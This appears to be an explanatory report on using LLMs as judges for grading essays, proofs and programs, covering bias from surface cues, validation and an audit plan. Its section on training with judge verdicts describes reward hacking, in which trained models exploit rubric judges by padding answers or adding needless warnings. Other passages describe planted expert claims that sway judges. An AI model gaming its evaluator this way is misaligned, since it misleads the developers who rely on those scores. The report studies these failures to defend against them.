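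The second explanation predicts this result, but the result is less certain than it looks. If each version went to about half the teachers, the 95% confidence interval for the 4.7-point gap runs from roughly zero to nine. The interval for the rubric extends about five points on either side of zero, so a moderate bias could remain. Quinn also acknowledges that the lengths of the two scales may have affected the result. Every teacher used the rubric second, and it measured something narrower than overall quality. A rubric can reduce bias by leaving out the aspects on which graders are most biased, but that may not be acceptable if those aspects are meant to count.

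Quinn suggests that bias might differ in mathematics, where it is easier to tell whether a student's answer is correct, but he didn't test this.

### Bias inside the model

*Inside the Unfair Judge* also examines how bias arises within a judge. An LLM processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations of three open models at the end of the prompt, just before the model gave its mark. They then compared the activations for answers with and without a cue, and used cases where the cue clearly changed the mark to find the direction in which the activations moved.

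Adding this direction to the activations for an unaltered answer changed the mark in much the same way as the cue did. Subtracting it when the cue was present brought the mark close to the original. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. This shows that moving the activations in that direction is enough to produce the biased mark, though the researchers don't claim it is the only way to produce it.

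The activations clustered by whether an answer contained a cue rather than by question set. A classifier could use them to distinguish altered from unaltered answers almost perfectly. Predicting which marks would fall was harder. On three sets of questions not used in training, the predictor ranked a pair of cases correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the judge seems to detect a cue whatever the subject, and something else determines whether the mark changes. The weighting model has the same two parts, a style estimate for every answer and a weight that depends on the check. However, many of the cues were added sentences, which are easy to detect.

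Each type of surface cue moved the judge's activations in its own direction. Substituting another cue's direction gave half the effect or less, but still about three to four times the effect of a random change. The cues therefore share something, but not a single signal for poor work. If training had taught the judge one general association between surface cues and poor work, the directions should have been much the same. Training could still have taught it to associate each cue with poor work separately. The study didn't examine the training text or test informal language or essays.

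Differences between generations of models suggest that these links don't come only from ordinary text. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with invented citations, while all five judges from 2026 avoided them. Citations probably accompany careful work in most training text, so that text alone is unlikely to teach a judge to avoid answers that contain them. A likely reason for the change is later training, in which developers teach a model what counts as a good answer. The newer judges may also be better at spotting implausible citations.

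A claim that most people preferred one answer changed 6 of 100 verdicts by Qwen3.8-27B, beyond the changes expected by chance, and 26 and 27 of 100 by two decision models built on it. The extra training may have made these two models more susceptible, but they also gave no written explanation before the verdict, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. To test the third explanation directly, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on texts in which informal writing goes with good work and the other on texts in which it goes with poor work.

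### Preferences that a mark out of ten can hide

The mathematics pairs in CALM show how much the output format matters. In one pair, both answers correctly work out that a pen costs a dollar. One is in plain English, while the "worse" one includes "boom, you got the mag price" and ends with "the pen's a dollar, dude". Other "worse" answers are needlessly ornate. Across the mathematics and science pairs, the judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues (2026) chose the clearer answer 94% to 98% of the time.

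A judge that scored both answers about the pen could give each of them 10 out of 10, and style would seem to make no difference. If it had to choose between them, it could only use presentation to decide. Jadhav and colleagues found near-zero penalties in mathematics, but marks there were close to the maximum, so the judges could still have had a strong preference for conventional wording. The preference in CALM is mostly legitimate, because the prompt asked for the better response overall and the worse one was meant to be less clear.

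A model's probability can also shift without changing its verdict. For four of the cues, including a claimed majority and an invented citation, the typical decision model kept its verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts while its probability moved by more than 0.10. This happened about as often as the verdict flipped, so counting only flips would miss roughly half of these larger reactions.

The scale doesn't explain everything, though. *Inside the Unfair Judge* used a strict prompt that lowered the average mark from about 8.5 to 5.5, leaving ample room for marks to rise or fall. Marks for school mathematics still fell the least on average, and negative cues still had much more effect than positive ones. For GPT-4.1, negative cues lowered marks by an average of 0.36 points, while positive cues raised them by 0.02. This may be because the original answers, which came from capable models, already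 looked competent, so praise added little.

### Uncertainty about the answer and about the mark

The evidence supports the first two explanations best, but it often can't separate them because both make the judge less certain. The weighting model can include both by splitting the spread of the check into two parts:

*c*² = *a*² + *m*²

Here *a* is the judge's uncertainty about the answer itself, such as whether a proof is valid, and *m* is its uncertainty about what mark that answer should get. A difficult proof might have an *a* of 1.2 and an *m* of 0.9, while an essay might have an *a* of 0.9 and an *m* of 1.2. Both give a *c* of 1.5, so in the earlier example both lose 1.5 points for informal wording. Measuring the size of the penalty can't show which kind of uncertainty caused it.

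Changing what the judge receives can reduce the penalty. An answer key reduces *a*, and a specific rubric mainly reduces *m*. In the solar-cell study by Han and colleagues, a key prevented most of the judge's errors, so uncertainty about the answer was clearly the main problem. For essays, the comparable evidence on bias comes from Quinn's study of teachers, not from LLMs. An experiment that varied only the style of the responses and gave the judge a key, a rubric or both would show how much each reduces the penalty.

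The first two explanations concern how much weight the judge gives style. The third concerns why informal wording suggests a 6, which is a different part of the model. If further training made informal wording suggest an 8, the penalty at a spread of 1.5 would fall from 1.5 points to 0.5, even if the judge were no better at checking answers and the rubric were just as vague.

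## Choosing and checking an LLM evaluator for each kind of task

Anyone setting up an LLM judge can give it a reference answer or a detailed rubric, split its task into smaller checks, have it compare answers in pairs, or combine several judges. Each option reduces only some errors.

### Reference answers

With a reference answer, the judge doesn't have to solve the problem itself. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They collected 2,000 answers to 1,000 reasoning questions, half of the answers correct, and had at least two people check each one. Twelve LLM judges then marked the answers with and without the reference. The table shows the accuracy of four of the judges.

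| Judge | With the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

Eleven of the twelve judges scored between 6 and 19 points lower without the reference. The exception, Llama 3.2 1B, did worse than chance with or without it, so a judge needs some ability of its own to benefit from a reference.

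Even with a reference, the judge has to recognize a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. GPT-4o correctly judged 95% of the numerical answers overall, but only 87% of those with several values and 78% of the equations. Judges often rejected correct answers because the values were in a different order from the reference or an equation was unsimplified. Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. Rejecting every answer in this set would score 70.9%, while GPT-4o scored 72.6% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.9%.

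A judge may also ignore the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to mark by the reference they were given. Each judge saw one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. These are some of the results on science questions, with replacements drawn at random from the answers to other questions.

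| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% with the replacement, and one that marked entirely by its own beliefs would score close to zero. Judges most often erred by rejecting an answer that matched the replacement.

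The judges' own beliefs seem to be the cause, because accuracy hardly fell when the replacement was the judge's own mistaken answer. A stricter instruction reduced GPT-4o's accuracy loss on the science questions from 49 points to 34, but step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66. With plausible replacements, however, reasoning reduced the loss from 22 points to 18.

Many of the random replacements were absurd, and a judge that ignores an absurd key may be more useful than one that follows it. But the same tendency could hurt a student who correctly uses a definition or recent fact from the course that the judge doesn't accept. GPT-5 mostly followed the reference, and in the physics study described earlier, GPT-5.2 followed even false solutions. With judges like these, an error in the key can lead to wrong marks. One precaution is to have the judge answer each question without the key, then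 have a teacher review every question where its answer differs from the key.

### Detailed rubrics and separate checks

A rubric specifies what should earn marks, which no reference answer can do for an essay. In Quinn's experiment, a specific rubric may also have reduced teachers' bias. Proof graders need a marking scheme to give partial credit. Making a rubric more detailed doesn't always help, though.

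Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five grading methods. They used four of them on 235 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, which experts had marked from 1 to 6:

- **One rubric:** the judge reads the exam's own rubric and gives one mark.
- **Expanded rubric:** another LLM first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
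- **Split criteria:** an LLM breaks the rubric into two criteria with three parts each, and a weighted sum of the parts gives the mark.
- **Tuned prompt:** software adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on machine-written practice essays.

The table gives the average error as a share of the scale. An error of 0.12 is about 0.6 points.

| Judge | One rubric | Expanded rubric | Split criteria | Tuned prompt |
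|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.125 | 0.155 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.167 | 0.300 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.180 | 0.137 |

Splitting the criteria didn't reduce the error for any judge. The researchers chose the weights using 85 machine-written examples, so poor weights may explain part of this result. They didn't test any reasoning models.

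The fifth method is to ask a yes-or-no question about each item on a list and add up the results. Dev and colleagues tested it on 48 biology questions with up to 22 items each, but not on essays. It reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 but raised GPT-4.1's from 0.120 to 0.144, an increase that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that smaller models have trouble tracking many criteria at once.

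Splitting worked much better on mathematics. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* replaced one overall judge, which agreed poorly with human markers, with five specialized ones. One checks the final answer. The others look for conclusions drawn from a few examples, missing steps, rounded numbers in place of exact ones, and arithmetic mistakes. A solution passes only if all five judges accept it. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93.

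That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose each judge's model using the same examples. Some of the improvement over the overall judge may also come from better models, since GPT-4o mini had an F1 score of 0.50 on missing steps and o4-mini had 0.96.

The arithmetic judge was the least accurate, at 71%. It turns calculations into code, but an LLM still has to copy each calculation correctly. In one example, the solution wrongly states that 3 + 27/27 + 2/3 = 4. The judge leaves the 2/3 out of its code, gets 3 + 27/27 = 4, and marks the step as correct.

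Splitting suits proofs because a single false step makes a proof invalid, so a strict "all must pass" rule matches the task. However, the rule can reject sound solutions because the judges' errors add up. If each of five judges independently accepts 96% of sound solutions, only 82% of sound solutions pass all five. In an essay, by contrast, a strong argument can make up for a weak introduction, and there is no simple rule for how much.

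Some parts of an essay suit separate checks. In a history essay, a judge with access to the sources can check whether the quotations are accurate, whether the dates are right and whether the student mentions an opposing view. Whether the student answers that view fairly is a matter of opinion. A checklist also doesn't show how the parts fit together. Two essays can both contain a thesis, three pieces of evidence and a counterargument, even if only one uses the evidence to support the thesis. So it makes sense to reserve some marks for the essay as a whole. Marking each criterion in a separate call can reduce halo, as it did for most of the judges in Sunkavalli's study, but the scores still omit any quality the criteria don't cover.

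### Comparing essays in pairs

No More Marking, a British company, sells schools a service in which judges choose the better of two pieces of writing instead of marking each one. A statistical model combines thousands of these choices into a scale. In the usual version of the model, if two essays have positions *a* and *b* on the scale,

probability that a judge chooses the first = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

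A gap of 1 means that judges choose the better essay 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

No More Marking first asked LLMs to give each essay a mark, but they made "baffling errors", according to the company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*. Asking them to compare two essays worked much better. One likely reason is that a judge's severity affects both essays equally and cancels out. The effect of a surface cue cancels only if both essays contain it, so a judge biased toward long essays will still favor them.

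By the company's own figures, AI judges now agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), both directors of the company, report that two people agree on about 85% of comparisons of creative writing, and that the AI agrees with people on 82% to 83%. In an earlier trial on non-fiction writing that Schools Week covered, the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions, while human judges had agreed with one another 87% of the time in a previous assessment.

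Suppose all pairs are equally hard and judges err independently. If two people agree on 85% of pairs, each differs from the consensus on about 8%. An AI that agrees with them on 82.5% differs from the consensus on about 11%. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and all judges, human or AI, agree more often when a set has many pairs in which one item is clearly better, so agreement rates from different sets aren't comparable.

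Christodoulou and Wheadon also report that AI judges agree with one another more than people do. They point out that this alone proves little, because an AI that measured only length would be perfectly consistent. As better evidence, they cite that the AI judges agree with people and that their scores rise with pupils' age along the curve earlier research would predict. But older pupils probably write longer essays, so a judge that rewarded length could produce a rising curve too.

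No More Marking found serious faults in an older judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 398 comparisons of stories by ten-year-olds. Reversing the order of the two stories changed 23% of its decisions. Human judges have almost no such bias. They chose the script on the left in 51% of 37 million decisions. When the prompt included two invented experts who preferred the weaker story, Claude changed 75% of its decisions. In one pair, its choice was reversed by notes at the end of the stories that described one story as expert and the other as weak. A student could add a note like that.

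Christodoulou writes that she can't find a systematic way to game the current judges, but she is describing her own attempts to think of one rather than a repeat of that experiment. As a safeguard, No More Marking has people make 10% of the judgements, so that two people see every script. A school that uses comparisons should also run each pair in both orders. It will still need some scripts with known marks, because a ranking doesn't show where the pass mark falls.

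### Several judges

Combining judges reduces only the errors they don't share. If each judge's errors have a standard deviation of *σ* and any two judges' errors correlate at *ρ*, the average of *k* judges has a standard deviation of

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*)

Averaging the scores of five judges reduces the error to 45% of a single judge's if their errors are independent, but only to 92% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

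LLM judges appear to share many of their errors. The three models that OpRaise tested on university essays agreed with one another much more than with the human markers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) found that GPT-4o mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but that the two made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. The judges could still have made these mistakes on different answers, in which case combining them would help.

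A panel may be more useful for finding doubtful cases than for improving the average. When its members disagree, a person can read the answer. This doesn't catch mistakes that all the members make, so someone also has to read a random sample of the answers they agree on.

### Validation when experts disagree

The usual way to validate a judge is to count how often it matches the pooled human label. This count can mislead when more than one rating is reasonable. Suppose ten markers must pass or fail a borderline essay. Three think only a pass is defensible, three think only a fail is, and four think either is. If those four choose to fail it, the vote is 7–3 for a fail. A judge that passes the essay then counts as wrong, even though seven of the ten markers would accept a pass.

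Guerdan and colleagues prove that such forced choices can't reveal how many raters found both options reasonable, even if raters make no careless mistakes. They recommend asking for every rating a rater would accept, or adding an option such as "maybe". In their simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

They also show how the usual method could select a poor judge for detecting toxic comments. Their data contained only forced choices, so they had to assume what share of the raters who hadn't called a comment toxic would have accepted that label. If that share was 30%, the usual method selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matched the human decision to allow or block a comment 55% of the time, while Mistral Small would have matched it 84% of the time. But if the share was 20% or less, Sonnet was the best choice, so the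 result depends on an assumption the data can't test. The later version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and reports that the usual method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those the alternative selected.

For essays, each marker could give a preferred mark and the lowest and highest marks they would accept. A judge's 64 is then less of a concern if the marker preferred 60 but would accept 56 to 65. The width of the ranges matters too, because almost any judge will satisfy markers who accept everything from 40 to 80.

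Combining different kinds of work into one agreement figure can hide poor performance on one of them. Suppose a judge is right about 196 of 200 programs, 48 of 60 proofs and 20 of 40 essays. Its overall agreement is 88%, although it is wrong about half the essays. Overall essay marks can also hide disagreement. Kay and colleagues found that people and LLMs often gave broadly similar overall marks, but their marks on individual criteria differed widely. Agreement at one institution may also not carry over to another, and OpRaise warns against treating results from one university as evidence that a system is ready for use elsewhere.

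### When verdicts train a model

Developers also use judges' scores to train models through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A judge's biases do more harm here than in ordinary marking, because training pushes the model toward whatever raises the score.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score with nearly the same equation as the one introduced earlier, but with a single bias term. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias term instead of the quality. If a list of unnecessary warnings adds half a point to the judge's score and correcting a subtle factual error adds only a tenth, the model will probably learn to add warnings first.

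The warnings would not increase a reward based on an answer key or a test suite, but these rewards have flaws too. An incorrect program can pass incomplete tests, and a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. On the problems in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, xAI's Grok 3 mini found the right answer 71.5% of the time, but only 6.0% of its solutions also passed all the checks on reasoning. An answer key would also have rewarded the 65.5% that reached the right answer but failed at least one of those checks. A poor judge can also misapply a good key. Yan and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics, using different judges to compare its answers with the references. Training with accurate judges clearly improved the model, but training with weak ones could leave it worse than before.

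Where no answer key exists, developers increasingly use rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions. Either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B judged its answers against a rubric for each question. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly credited and counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

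With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects. The share can rise even if the model isn't exploiting more errors. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong early on and 39 of 60 later, the share rises from 39% to 65% only because real improvements have become rarer. But the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, also began to fall partway through training with GPT-4o mini, while it kept rising to the end with GPT-OSS-120B.

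A better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. Even when a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, strong LLM judges preferred its answers when they used the rubric and the original model's answers when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but the judges rated them lower for accuracy, relevance and conciseness. Most of the gains came from criteria that reward including something, which a model can satisfy by writing more. The judges without a rubric were LLMs too, so their preference doesn't prove that the answers got worse.

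Several remedies are under study. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the model can't keep optimizing for the same criteria. Removing 30% to 50% worked best. The method probably does little about a bias that affects every criterion, such as a preference for a confident tone. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins.

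Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how likely it is to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main training runs, this measure rose and leveled off roughly in step with the stronger judges' scores. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, even after the answers had stopped improving.

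### Should automated marking be limited to objective subjects?

Jadhav and colleagues recommend that schools use automatic LLM grading only for objective assessments. There is a good case for this, because an unfair mark is easier to challenge when the answer can be checked, and essay marks still have large errors after calibration.

The subject of a task is a poor guide to whether an LLM judge is safe to use. Proofs and programs would both count as objective, but in the studies described earlier, GPT-5.2 Pro passed more than a third of the flawed university proofs and GPT-4o passed more than a third of the wrong Python programs. The more reliable methods in mathematics and code use an answer key, a test or a proof checker, so a better rule would be to automate the final mark only where a procedure like these can determine it.

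New Zealand's national qualifications authority also uses a closely supervised automatic system to mark the writing test in its literacy assessment (NZQA, 2026). An outside research body has reviewed the system twice, people re-mark some of the scripts, and NZQA retrains the model after each round of tests. NZQA reports no substantial differences by gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic group in how well the system agrees with human markers. Because NZQA maintains this model for one test, these results are weak evidence about how well a general-purpose LLM would mark with a teacher's rubric.

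How accurate a judge needs to be also depends on the consequences of an error. A wrong comment on a draft does little harm if a teacher is available to correct it, but a wrong fail in a final exam can delay a student by a year. A judge that isn't accurate enough for the exam may still be useful for the draft.

### An audit plan for essays, proofs and programs

Suppose 300 students on a course each submit an essay marked out of 100, a proof marked out of 7 and a program. Before using an LLM judge, the teachers decide what results they would accept, then test it on the previous year's work.

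| | Essays | Proofs | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the mark | The full rubric | A reference solution and a marking scheme | Tests for correctness, with a judge only for readability |
| Work to check | 60 essays from across the mark range | 80 proofs, 40 of them flawed | 20 correct programs that use different methods and 20 with known faults |
| Human standard | Two markers, who also record the marks they would accept | Two markers, who discuss any disagreement about validity | The known faults, and a teacher's check of every surprising result |
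| Main results | Average signed error, typical error and spread of marks | Flawed proofs passed, valid proofs failed and error in points | Correct programs failed and faulty programs passed |
| Minimum for use | Typical error no larger than the gap between two markers | No more than one flawed proof passed | No correct program failed, and a new test for every missed fault |

The teachers should write and adjust the prompts using work from outside the test sample, because a prompt tuned to that sample will look better than it is. This work should come from real students, since tuning the prompt on machine-written essays nearly tripled GPT-4o's error in the RAND study.

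Sixty essays are enough to measure the judge's severity fairly well. If its differences from the human marks have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average difference will be accurate to within about 2 points. Comparing groups of students takes far more essays. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in bias between two groups, the teachers would need about 112 essays from each. They would have to combine several years of results or accept that they can't rule out a gap of that size.

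Similarly, a judge that passes none of the 40 flawed proofs in the sample could still pass up to about 7% of flawed proofs in general. The sample should include neat, confidently written proofs with a single false step, because a judge that catches only obvious errors would do well if the sample contained no subtle ones.

The teachers should then try to mislead the judges:

- They rewrite 20 essays in informal English and have different people mark the two versions, to see whether the judge penalizes the change more than people do.
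- They add a sentence to some essays and proofs claiming that an expert has approved the work.
- They add "correct code" as a comment in some of the programs, which should leave the readability mark unchanged and can't affect the tests.

The judge should also mark 20 of the essays and 20 of the proofs several times, unchanged, to measure noise. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that LLM judges are often inconsistent with themselves.

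If each essay takes 15 minutes to mark, double-marking 60 of them takes 30 hours, while marking all 300 essays once takes 75 hours. For a single class, the essay audit could use up much of the time the judge was meant to save. The audit makes more sense for a large course or one that will keep the same rubric for years.

If the essay judge meets the standard, it acts as a second marker, and a teacher still marks every essay. When the two marks differ by more than 10 points, another teacher reads the essay without seeing either mark. A person reads every proof that the judge fails and a random fifth of those it passes. For programs, the testing software records the result directly, and a student can appeal by showing that a test contradicts the assignment. Whenever the model, the rubric or the type of assignment changes, the teachers repeat the affected part of the audit.
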